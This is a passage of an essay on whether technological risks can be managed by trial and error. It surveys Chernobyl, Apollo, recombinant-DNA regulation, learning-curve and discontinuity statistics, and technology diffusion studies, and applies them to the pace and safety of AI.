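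The control rods had a separate fault. Operators lower these rods into a reactor to absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. The RBMK's rods had sections of graphite below the absorbing part. When a fully raised rod began to descend, its graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the reactor, and the reaction there briefly sped up. An emergency shutdown inserted many rods together, so it could increase the power just when the operators most needed to reduce it.

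Engineers saw this effect more than two years before the accident. In a letter of 2 February 1984, NIKIET (1984), the institute that designed the reactor, reported that reactivity (how strongly the chain reaction tends to grow) had risen as individual rods moved during start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists among the accident's causes a poor safety culture in the responsible organisations, which had long known of important weaknesses but had not fixed them.

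The first international diagnosis also put too much emphasis on the operators' actions. The IAEA's safety advisory group based its September 1986 report mainly on Soviet evidence. It later revised the report and shifted the emphasis to the faulty design of the control rods (IAEA 1993). The revised report's foreword points to a lack of feedback from operating experience (IAEA 1992). Better operator training alone would have left the control rod fault in the other RBMK reactors.

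Soviet secrecy made the problem worse, but similar problems occur without it. Morone and Woodhouse report that engineers had identified a flaw at another American reactor, Davis-Besse, several years before the same type of flaw led to the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The information reached the Nuclear Regulatory Commission but apparently got lost among the thousands of reports of minor mishaps it received every year. Companies also hesitated to propose improvements for new reactors, because regulators might then make them rebuild the old ones. In both countries, people noticed the fault, but the process of correcting it stalled.

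*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, nevertheless counts nuclear power as a success in managing risk. It puts Chernobyl's toll at about 35 deaths soon afterwards and a projected 4,000 from cancer, compared with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired power in the United States in 2010 alone. The comparison is fair as a measure of harm so far, but the failure to act on the 1984 letter is no less worrying, because the size of the disaster depended on the reactor and not on how well its designers had responded to the warning.

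### The Apollo landing

Apollo 11 landed two people on the Moon on 20 July 1969, on the first attempt. By then NASA had tested nearly every part of the mission on flights where a failure would have been less serious or easier to escape.

| Flight | Date | What it tried for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 4 | November 1967 | The Saturn V rocket, without a crew |
| Apollo 5 | January 1968 | The lunar module in Earth orbit, without a crew |
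| Apollo 7 | October 1968 | The command module in Earth orbit, with a crew |
| Apollo 8 | December 1968 | A crewed flight around the Moon |
| Apollo 9 | March 1969 | The lunar module in Earth orbit, with a crew |
| Apollo 10 | May 1969 | The descent to about 15 kilometres above the Moon |

Robotic Surveyor probes had also landed on the Moon and shown that the ground would bear a spacecraft's weight. The steps left for Apollo 11 were the last part of the descent, the landing, work on the surface and the take-off.

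The testing killed three astronauts, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee, when fire broke out in the Apollo 1 cabin during a rehearsal on the launch pad on 27 January 1967. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, and ordinary materials burn fiercely in those conditions. The hatch opened inwards, and the pressure of the fire held it shut. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket carried no fuel. Its earlier Mercury and Gemini spacecraft had also used pure oxygen without a fatal fire, so this was another failure after a run of success.

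NASA then replaced much of the flammable material, fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, and filled the cabin with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen for launch. No Apollo crew flew for 21 months after the fire. If the same fire had broken out on the way to the Moon, the crew would also have died, and investigators would have had no cabin to examine.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the Moon landing to argue that people can succeed on a first critical try (see the later section on his argument). The landing is good evidence that earlier tests can inform a first attempt. But Apollo's engineers could test most parts of the mission separately in conditions close to the real ones, and the Moon did not change in response to their tests. Even so, dangerous faults remained. In April 1970, after two successful landings, an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, and the crew survived by using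 the lunar module as a lifeboat. NASA could also have tried again if Apollo 11 had crashed, though the crash would have been a tragedy.

### Making errors survivable

The Apollo flights are an example of an approach that Morone and Woodhouse found in the regulation of dangerous civilian technologies. Where errors would do too much damage or come to light too late for ordinary trial and error, they advise changing the circumstances until it can work, instead of trying to plan everything in advance. From their five American cases they drew these strategies:

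- Protect against the worst outcome, for instance by containing an accident or banning the riskiest uses.
- Err on the side of caution when setting those protections.
- Test for the danger deliberately.
- Decide which risks to study first, since nobody can study them all.
- Look for small errors and learn from them.

As people learn more about the danger, they loosen or tighten the first protections.

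Their best example is the gene-splicing research mentioned earlier. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to insert DNA from an animal tumour virus into a common gut bacterium. Colleagues feared that an infected laboratory worker might start an epidemic, and Berg cancelled the experiment. In 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked biologists to postpone the experiments that seemed most hazardous, and they did so voluntarily. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules that banned six types of experiment. For other experiments, the rules set containment requirements according to the possible danger. These could include air locks and bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory.

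Researchers then tested the fears one at a time. To see whether the weakened bacteria could settle in people, they had volunteers swallow up to ten billion of them, and all the bacteria died within days. In a "worst-case" experiment, researchers tried to make a dangerous organism by inserting a virus's DNA into the bacteria, which they then gave to mice. Of thirteen combinations, only one caused illness, and much less often than the virus did by itself. By the spring of 1982 the NIH no longer banned any category of experiment.

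Critics pointed out that the one harmful combination had caused infection by a route that did not exist before gene splicing. They also suspected that biologists had united to protect their research, and noted that the NIH both funded and regulated the work. Morone and Woodhouse accept that self-interest probably played some part but doubt that it explains the outcome. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same double role, yet experts still argued publicly about nuclear power. They think a better explanation is that biologists could contain and test the danger, while the risk of a reactor meltdown had to remain largely hypothetical.

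That explanation limits how far the success applies to other technologies. Morone and Woodhouse call gene splicing the easiest of their five problems, and none of the five cases used all the strategies fully. Early American nuclear reactors were small enough for regulators to rely on a strong building to contain an accident. By the late 1960s reactors were so large that nobody could guarantee this, and regulators had to rely mainly on preventing accidents.

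Very rare accidents make it hard to tell whether prevention is working. In 1982 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a safety goal which implied that, for a reactor with 200 people living within a mile, the probability of an accident killing a hundred people should be no more than one in a million per year. If a hundred reactors just met that standard, such an accident would happen about once in ten thousand years. Several decades without one would therefore be almost no evidence that the reactors met the goal.

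Analysts can estimate the probability of a disaster before one happens by listing the chains of smaller failures that could cause it and adding up the probability of each chain. They base these probabilities on experience with parts such as pumps and pipes. The total will be too low if they overlook a chain, much as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb overlooked a reaction, or if one fault disables several safety systems that they had treated as independent.

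Where evidence of an error comes too slowly, Morone and Woodhouse suggested trying several approaches at once. The Manhattan Project did this with methods of enriching uranium, because it did not have time to wait for one to fail before starting another. Morone and Woodhouse offered much less for problems in which an error would be catastrophic and no feedback would come in time. Their main suggestion was to practise in simulations, as pilots do for emergencies, and they admitted that little was known about which strategies suit such problems.

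### Collingridge's dilemma

Fluorocarbons and leaded petrol also fit Collingridge's dilemma, in which a technology is easy to change only before people know what is wrong with it. By the time the harm was clear, whole industries depended on these products. Collingridge based his argument mainly on nuclear power, pollution and the car in the 1960s and 1970s. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews the decades since and concludes that the dilemma is real but less disabling than its starkest version suggests.

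People can sometimes predict the harm from a new technology because it resembles harm they already understand. Engineers can predict the pollution from a new engine because the chemistry of burning fuel has not changed. Control still tends to come late. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road, for example, before they began to clean them up. The article calls this a success only assuming that the environment does not suddenly collapse or change irreversibly in the meantime.

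The article finds that control has also worked well where people could build precautions into equipment and routines, as with nuclear power and airliners, and where the danger came from research itself, as with gene splicing. Control has worked less well for harms with newly discovered causes, for risks that depend heavily on how people and institutions respond to an innovation, and for broad, loosely defined capabilities with many uses.

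AI mostly resembles the difficult group. Developers cannot list in advance everything that people will do with a general-purpose model, and much of the harm depends on those uses. But developers train the most capable models in a fairly small number of large data centres. Nuclear power had a similar advantage, because most of the danger was concentrated in a few plants, which technically competent organisations ran and regulators could inspect.

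## Statistics: whether technologies improve smoothly or in jumps

Hand-picked case histories cannot show what usually happens, but data on many technologies can. Cost studies have found that many technologies get cheaper at fairly steady rates for decades. But one research group that looked for sudden jumps in performance found that about a third of the trends it examined contained at least one jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. The results differ partly because the cost studies follow a product once it is on sale, while the search for jumps also covered cases where a new kind of machine overtook an old one.

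### Learning curves

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time total output doubled. This pattern is called a learning curve, an experience curve or Wright's law. Its formula is

c(x) = c₁x^(−b)

where x is the number of units made so far, c(x) is the cost of the latest unit, c₁ is the cost of the first, and b sets how quickly costs fall. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so each doubling cuts it by the share 1 − 2^(−b). If b = 0.322, then 2^(−b) = 0.8, and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth about $51. The cost does not reach $10 until roughly the 1,275th unit.

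A rival formula uses time instead of output. Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for any cost that falls by a constant percentage each year, or c(t) = c₀e^(−mt). If Wright's law describes the real cause, progress stops when production stops, whereas under Moore's law it continues even without production.

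### How well the curves predict

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested these two laws and four others on 62 technologies, including chemicals, transistors and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. It used hindcasting, which means fitting each formula to a technology's data up to some past year and comparing the resulting forecasts with what happened next.

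Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. From 37,745 errors, Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the typical error, measured in base-10 logarithms, began at about 0.17 and grew by about 0.025 for each year ahead. A ten-year forecast was therefore typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5 (0.42² ≈ 0.18, and 10^0.18 ≈ 1.5), and a twenty-year forecast by a factor of nearly 3.

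Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how uncertain forecasts of technology costs should be. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the average from the last m yearly changes, the expected squared error τ years ahead is proportional to τ + τ²/m. The first term comes from the accumulating shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. With m = 5, the sum is 1.2 at one year and 30 at ten, so the typical error is five times as large at ten years as at one.

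Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, using 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years. The errors grew as the forecasts reached further ahead, as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected until Farmer and Lafond allowed each year's shock to carry over partly into the next. Some trends changed abruptly, but not often or sharply enough to make the forecasts useless. Expert opinion has sometimes done worse. For several decades, experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three.

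The rates of improvement varied enormously:

| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% |
| Transistors | 38 | 39% |
| Solar panels | 34 | 10% |
| Beer (Japan) | 18 | 3% |
| Milk (US) | 79 | 2% |

The technologies that improved fastest also deviated most from their own trends. Forecasts for a technology changing as quickly as AI should therefore have wide margins of error, even if AI follows the usual pattern.

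The sample also makes progress look more regular than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including petrol and nuclear electricity. That was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but the results only describe how technologies improve when they do. Some don't become cheaper even over long periods. Coal, for example, costs about what it did in 1890, after adjusting for inflation.

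### What a steady curve says about trial and error

Many people see a learning curve as the result of many small trials. Each unit a factory makes is a chance to notice waste or a defect and change something. Each change has a small effect, so unit cost falls smoothly, much as steamboats became safer through many small improvements. On this view, cumulative output measures how much practice the makers have had.

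But the same curve can appear even when producers learn nothing from practice. Suppose costs fall at a rate m because time passes, while cumulative output grows exponentially at a rate g. Then cost and output will obey Wright's law with b = m/g. If m is 0.10 a year and g is 0.31, b is about 0.32, which is the 20 percent curve in the example above. The technology scholar Devendra Sahal pointed this out, and Nagy and colleagues confirmed that output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case they studied. Forecast errors do not help distinguish the two laws either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law forecasts too high or too low, the other usually does the same.

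Larger factories can also make production cheaper. Nagy and colleagues tested a formula that uses only each year's output, which reflects scale but not past experience. Its forecasts were worse than those of Wright's law over short periods, which suggests that experience matters. But they were not much worse, so scale probably matters too.

A falling cost curve can reflect switches to cheaper models as well as improvement within each model, as the history of rockets shows. *From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) uses data on 4,405 launches between 1960 and 2025. The average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell from about $87,000 to $3,900 in 2024 dollars, or by 21 percent for each doubling of the total payload launched. Within a given family of rockets, the cost fell by only about 6 percent per doubling. Before 1995, costs within families rose, and the average fell entirely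 because customers switched to cheaper rockets. Since then, switching has still saved more than learning within families.

Governments and companies tried over 330 rocket configurations and dropped many of them. Choosing among rival designs is also a kind of trial and error, but it differs from what Wright described. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that he considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design. Refining one design requires makers to survive and understand their mistakes, while choosing among many requires alternatives and failures that affect only the design that caused them.

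### The search for jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for exceptions to steady progress. It collected around ninety suggestions of possible jumps, many from people answering its questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives.

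The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In their example, a technology was at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new invention then takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old rate but took five, so the jump counts as 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least a hundred years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation of it.

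They found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained at least one of these large, robust jumps. On average, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance per year of such a jump, but these jumps accounted for 14 percent of all the progress.

The first nuclear weapons caused one of the largest jumps in technological progress. Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as its weight in TNT. AI Impacts estimated that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend in chemical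 explosives, because nuclear weapons use a different source of energy.

John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, in a modified bomber. Ocean liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. The flight took around 16 hours, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Yet aeroplanes had been improving step by step since 1903. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane was already about as fast as the record-holding liner of 1909, but it could fly only hundreds of feet. Gains in aeroplane speed didn't affect the Atlantic record until an aeroplane could cover the roughly 1,600 miles of ocean, so sixteen years of gains appeared in the record at once.

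Several famous inventions caused no large jump on the measures AI Impacts examined. Penicillin did not cause a sudden large drop in American syphilis deaths, partly because doctors already had an effective, if unpleasant, drug. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, a neural network that did unusually well in a 2012 image-recognition contest, was only a few years ahead of the trend, though the contest had a very short history for comparison.

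Grace also noticed that jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, people surprised by a jump should expect to have less time than before to deal with the next advance.

### What major advances had in common

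Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the AI Impacts study, later described four patterns in the histories he had read. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, reports that:

- the first version of a new technology is usually almost useless;
- improvement then speeds up;
- lesser-known advances usually come shortly before the famous one;
- experts disagree about what will work until somebody shows that it does.

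The first pattern is the most relevant to trial and error. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication. Korzekwa explains that engineers reach a milestone most easily by pushing one measure of performance to its limit and sacrificing the others. Alcock and Brown's aircraft, for example, needed range to cross the Atlantic but did not need to carry bombs. Engineers who try to go straight to a practical machine have no crude version to learn from, so they have to iterate less and rely more on inference. Theodore Maiman built the first laser while his competitors worked on designs that were more obviously useful but much harder to get right.

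A weak first version of a technology is safer to learn from because its faults can do only limited damage. This advantage doesn't last as long when the technology then improves rapidly. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, but after the invention of the laser in 1960, it doubled every six months for more than fifteen years. Surgeons were using lasers on eyes within eighteen months of the invention.

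Nuclear weapons are Korzekwa's clearest exception to the first pattern. The Manhattan Project had to work fast, in secret and with extremely scarce materials, so its scientists solved many practical problems before they tested anything. He thinks they would probably have built a test device too large and clumsy to use as a weapon without those pressures. He infers that a multibillion-dollar government effort might likewise produce an AI system that poses a global risk from its first version.

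Korzekwa offers these patterns as impressions and did not test them statistically. He thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that at least one is mostly wrong. Most of his examples came from the list of suspected jumps, which favours advances with a clear first version. AI may not have a clear first version. If developers keep enlarging and adjusting existing systems, there may be no single crude prototype that everybody learns from.

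### How much depends on the measure

The same invention can be a huge jump on one measure and no advance on another. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend in explosive power per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they were a cheaper source of explosive power. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, represented about 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in the speed of sending a short message. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

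The measured size of a jump also depends on which curve researchers fit to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially. But the size of British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and extending that curve reduces the jump to 11 or 13 years.

The 16 trends in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. This makes sense, because someone with enough money can build an enormous ship even without demand for it. The *Great Eastern*, for example, never filled its cargo holds. Jumps in overall value are harder to achieve because many things have to improve together. Grace cautions, though, that single features are also easier to measure, so jumps in them are easier to find.

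Smooth improvement in a technology can also have sudden consequences. A commenter on a later essay about these statistics asked whether progress in large ships was continuous for the Aztecs or Tokugawa Japan. European shipbuilders had improved their vessels over centuries, but people on other continents encountered the result all at once. AI could affect the public similarly if developers improved it gradually in private and then released it, or if it became cheap enough to quickly replace a whole occupation.

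Commenters on the same essay also disagreed about whether GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was a jump. Some argued that it continued an existing trend, since its errors in predicting text had fallen about as much as expected from its greater size. Others replied that it might still have been a jump in reasoning or writing code. Both views could be true. A jump in any one important ability could matter, so the chance of at least one such jump is higher than the rate for a single trend suggests.

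### A base rate for AI

AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figure of 32 percent as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to correct for this in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had no interest in jumps. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 12, or 24 percent, had made a big jump. He then guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or roughly 10 percent.

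That guess has some support. AI Impacts had already examined seven of the technologies that Sempere thought had plausibly made a big jump, and three passed its test. Applying that share to his 24 percent gives about 10 percent again. But seven cases is a small sample, and the 24 percent depends on one person's quick judgments.

For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to about 30 percent, partly because of GPT-3, but said he had no principled way to make the adjustment. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives a reason to adjust less. Some people expect a jump because adding computing power might bring outsized gains. If it does, developers have a strong incentive to add it early, so they should already be using extremely large amounts by the time AI reaches any given level. A 10 to 30 percent chance of a large jump at some point in AI's development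 seems a fair but weak starting estimate.

Even this range is less informative than it looks, because AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. If a measure of AI doubles every four months, as measures of AI time horizons roughly have recently, a ten-year jump would require thirty doublings at once, a roughly billionfold increase. A new system eight times as capable as the last would be only one year ahead, too little for AI Impacts to count. AI could therefore change more in a day than most technologies do in decades and still be classed as improving smoothly.

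A base rate for performance is also weak evidence about safety. Gradual progress does help with safety, because people can study weaker systems before they have to rely on stronger ones. But the cost studies don't record accidents, and a safety improvement can appear in them as a step backwards if it raises costs. Farmer and Lafond note that making electricity cleaner and safer has raised the cost of coal and nuclear power. AI could likewise become cheaper without people learning to control it.

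Two bridges show that jumps in performance can be a poor guide to failures. The George Washington Bridge of 1931 is one of the ten events on AI Impacts' list because its main span was so much longer than any before it. Its designer left out the usual stiffening trusses, relying on a then-unconfirmed theory that the weight of a long deck would help to steady it. The bridge still stands. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, but its main span was shorter than the George Washington's, so it does not appear on a graph of record spans.

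## Studies of how quickly technologies spread

A technology can improve for years before many people use it. Economists have found that, for most of the last two centuries, new technologies took decades to spread. Anyone who hopes that slow adoption will give people time to correct AI's faults is assuming that AI will spread like earlier technologies, and that it can do serious harm only once many people use it.

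### How long technologies take to arrive

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008), Comin and Hobijn estimated how long 15 major technologies, from steamships to the internet, took to reach countries around the world. They call the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country the adoption lag.

They inferred each arrival date from the way use grew afterwards. In their model, use grows fastest just after a technology arrives. Leaving out the terms for national income, the logarithm of a country's use in year t is

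m(t) = a + bt + c ln(t − T)

where T is the year of arrival, a reflects how heavily the country uses the technology, and b and c are the same for every country. The last term adds c/(t − T) to the growth rate, so it adds five times as much ten years after arrival as it does after fifty. If growth is slowing more sharply in one country than in another, the technology probably arrived there more recently. For steam and motor ships, the method gives arrival dates of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

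Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 country-technology pairs and got usable estimates for 836. Most of the other estimates implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented. Among the usable estimates, the average lag between invention and adoption was 47 years and the median was 35. In the published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010), the average is 45 years.

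The lags have become much shorter. On average, a technology invented ten years after another had a lag 4.3 years shorter. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the data to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. The range is very wide:

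| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 78 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The figures probably overstate how quickly the newest technologies spread. Fink and colleagues measured 4G by the number of people within reach of a signal, whether or not they had a phone that could use it. Their 4G data also end in 2023, fourteen years after the first network launched in 2009, so the average leaves out countries with longer lags. Not all recent inventions spread quickly. Solar power took longer to spread than electricity did, and electric cars took about as long as the first petrol cars.

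A chatbot can reach a country as soon as its developer offers it there, so the lag before AI arrives may be close to zero. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that over two centuries poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon technologies arrived, but fell further behind in how much they used them. The history of how much technologies were used is therefore more informative about AI than the history of when they first arrived.

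### Why factories waited for electricity

The best-known study of slow adoption, the economist Paul David's *Computer and Dynamo*, is about American factories. In the 1980s, economists were puzzled that computers were spreading quickly while productivity barely grew. David argued that something similar had happened with the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity. Factories first used electric motors to drive machinery in about 1883, but in 1900 motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power for factory machines.

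Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how factories changed over in stages:

1. **Steam.** One large steam engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.
2. **One big motor.** Owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. This saved some fuel or gave the mill access to distant water power, but work on the factory floor went on as before.
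3. **Group drive.** Engineers gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, so one group could stop while the others ran.
4. **Unit drive.** Each machine got its own motor, and the shafts disappeared.

Most of the benefit came with the last stage, because it let owners redesign the factory. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of in rows under a shaft. Buildings could be lighter and have a single storey because they no longer had to support heavy shafting. Workers could alter one department without shutting down the rest.

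Factory owners put off electrifying because their old factories still worked and replacing them did not pay. Electricity from central power stations became much cheaper only after about 1914. People also had to learn how to design electric factories. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes David's point that the details had to be worked out in many kinds of factory and many places, which gradually produced a supply of experienced architects and engineers. Much of the delay therefore came from trial and error by the technology's users after it had been invented.

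*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1 percent a year. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent to nearly 80 percent in the same decade. Productivity improved in almost every branch of manufacturing, which suggests a common cause.

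Higher wages were another common cause, alongside electricity. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to reorganise. David and Wright think the two changes reinforced each other, so the 1920s cannot show how much electricity would have achieved by itself.

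Countries that start later can move faster. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, yet by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright explain that a follower can copy a developed technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. They also warn against using the dynamo to forecast computers. The comparison shows that a long delay before the benefits appear is not strange, but it is no basis for predicting how long another technology's delay will last, or even that a surge will follow.

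### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) apply this history to AI. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They present this view both as a prediction of the median outcome and as advice on how to treat AI.

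They argue that progress has a speed limit at every stage between a new method and its effect on society. Narayanan's slides for a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology* divide diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation, which gives four stages:

| Stage | Example | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | A capable model may be too unreliable for a product |
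| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and some uses are dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software made to suit each person | Organisations, laws and customs have to change |

A high test score can be a poor guide to usefulness. Narayanan notes that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Official projections still show the profession growing. Narayanan adds that nobody seems to have identified an ability that explains this, so a job may be more than a list of tasks.

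The essay's argument most relevant to trial and error is that developers improve many products by watching how they fail in use, so a product cannot improve much faster than people adopt it. Self-driving cars took decades partly because developers needed road trials to discover unusual situations. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, mentions driverless Waymo cars that crowded into a car park beside blocks of flats at night and kept honking at one another, a problem engineers would probably have struggled to predict before the cars were in use.

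If all AI worked this way, the fourth condition for trial and error would be met almost automatically, because the technology could not advance faster than the feedback that corrects it. But developers can train a model on mathematics or programming without any customers, since a computer can check the answers, and AI has improved fastest at tasks like these. The speed limit applies to driving and medicine, but it is much weaker for the abilities that matter most in building better AI.

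Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous, and they cite a hospital tool as an example. Epic, which sells patient-record software, offered a model that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers tested it on records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the tool missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis, or 67 percent, despite frequent alerts. Epic had defined sepsis by the treatment patients received, whereas the researchers used diagnostic criteria. A model that learns from treatment can look accurate by flagging patients whom doctors are already treating.

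*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. This version used a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and Epic trained it on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* then tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The new version would give a random patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a random patient without it between 82 and 92 percent of the time. Results still varied widely between institutions, and staff got many false alarms. So even this partial remedy came at least three years after the period covered by the Michigan data.

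The sepsis tool is good evidence that a model can do well in development and badly in use, but it does little to support the idea that danger slows adoption. Epic's first version became one of the most widely used tools of its kind, spreading faster than knowledge of its faults. Hospitals commonly install such tools without first checking them on their own patients.

By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had changed their emphasis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, although AI agents could not yet do open-ended research in their own CRUX tests. They still think that how quickly people and organisations change will determine how quickly AI affects society.

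Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and others reply that clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but think the next step is to ask whether testing could safely become faster. They also criticise resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers, and they think slow adoption can lead to deaths.

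### What the adoption surveys count

This position predicts that AI's use and effects will grow much more slowly than its abilities. Better models cannot refute it, so the relevant test is how much people actually use AI. Three American and international surveys from late 2026 give very different impressions:

- A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 percent.
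- Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53 percent of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it daily.
- McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) reported that 37 percent of companies in its survey saw any effect of AI on their operating profit, a share that had stopped rising.

These figures are compatible because the Census Bureau counts businesses, most of which are small, while Gallup counts workers, many of whom have large employers. Suppose there are 90 firms with 5 workers each and 10 firms with 500 each. If all the large firms and 15 of the small ones use AI, then 25 percent of firms use it, but those firms employ 93 percent of the workers. If slightly more than half of their workers use it, the shares of firms and workers using AI are close to the Census and Gallup figures.

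The threshold matters just as much. Someone who asked a chatbot for help twice last spring may count as a user in Gallup's broader figure but not in its daily one. McKinsey asked about a result, which is a harder test than use. Thousands of a company's employees can use AI without changing its profits, perhaps because they save only a few minutes each, or because competitors save the same amount and prices fall.

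Time spent is probably the best measure of how deeply AI has spread into work. Narayanan's slides give an earlier estimate that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The slides put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about a quarter more productive. Electric motors were at a similar stage by this kind of measure in 1900, when they supplied less than 5 percent of factory power. Generative AI reached this stage in only a few years, compared with seventeen for electric motors.

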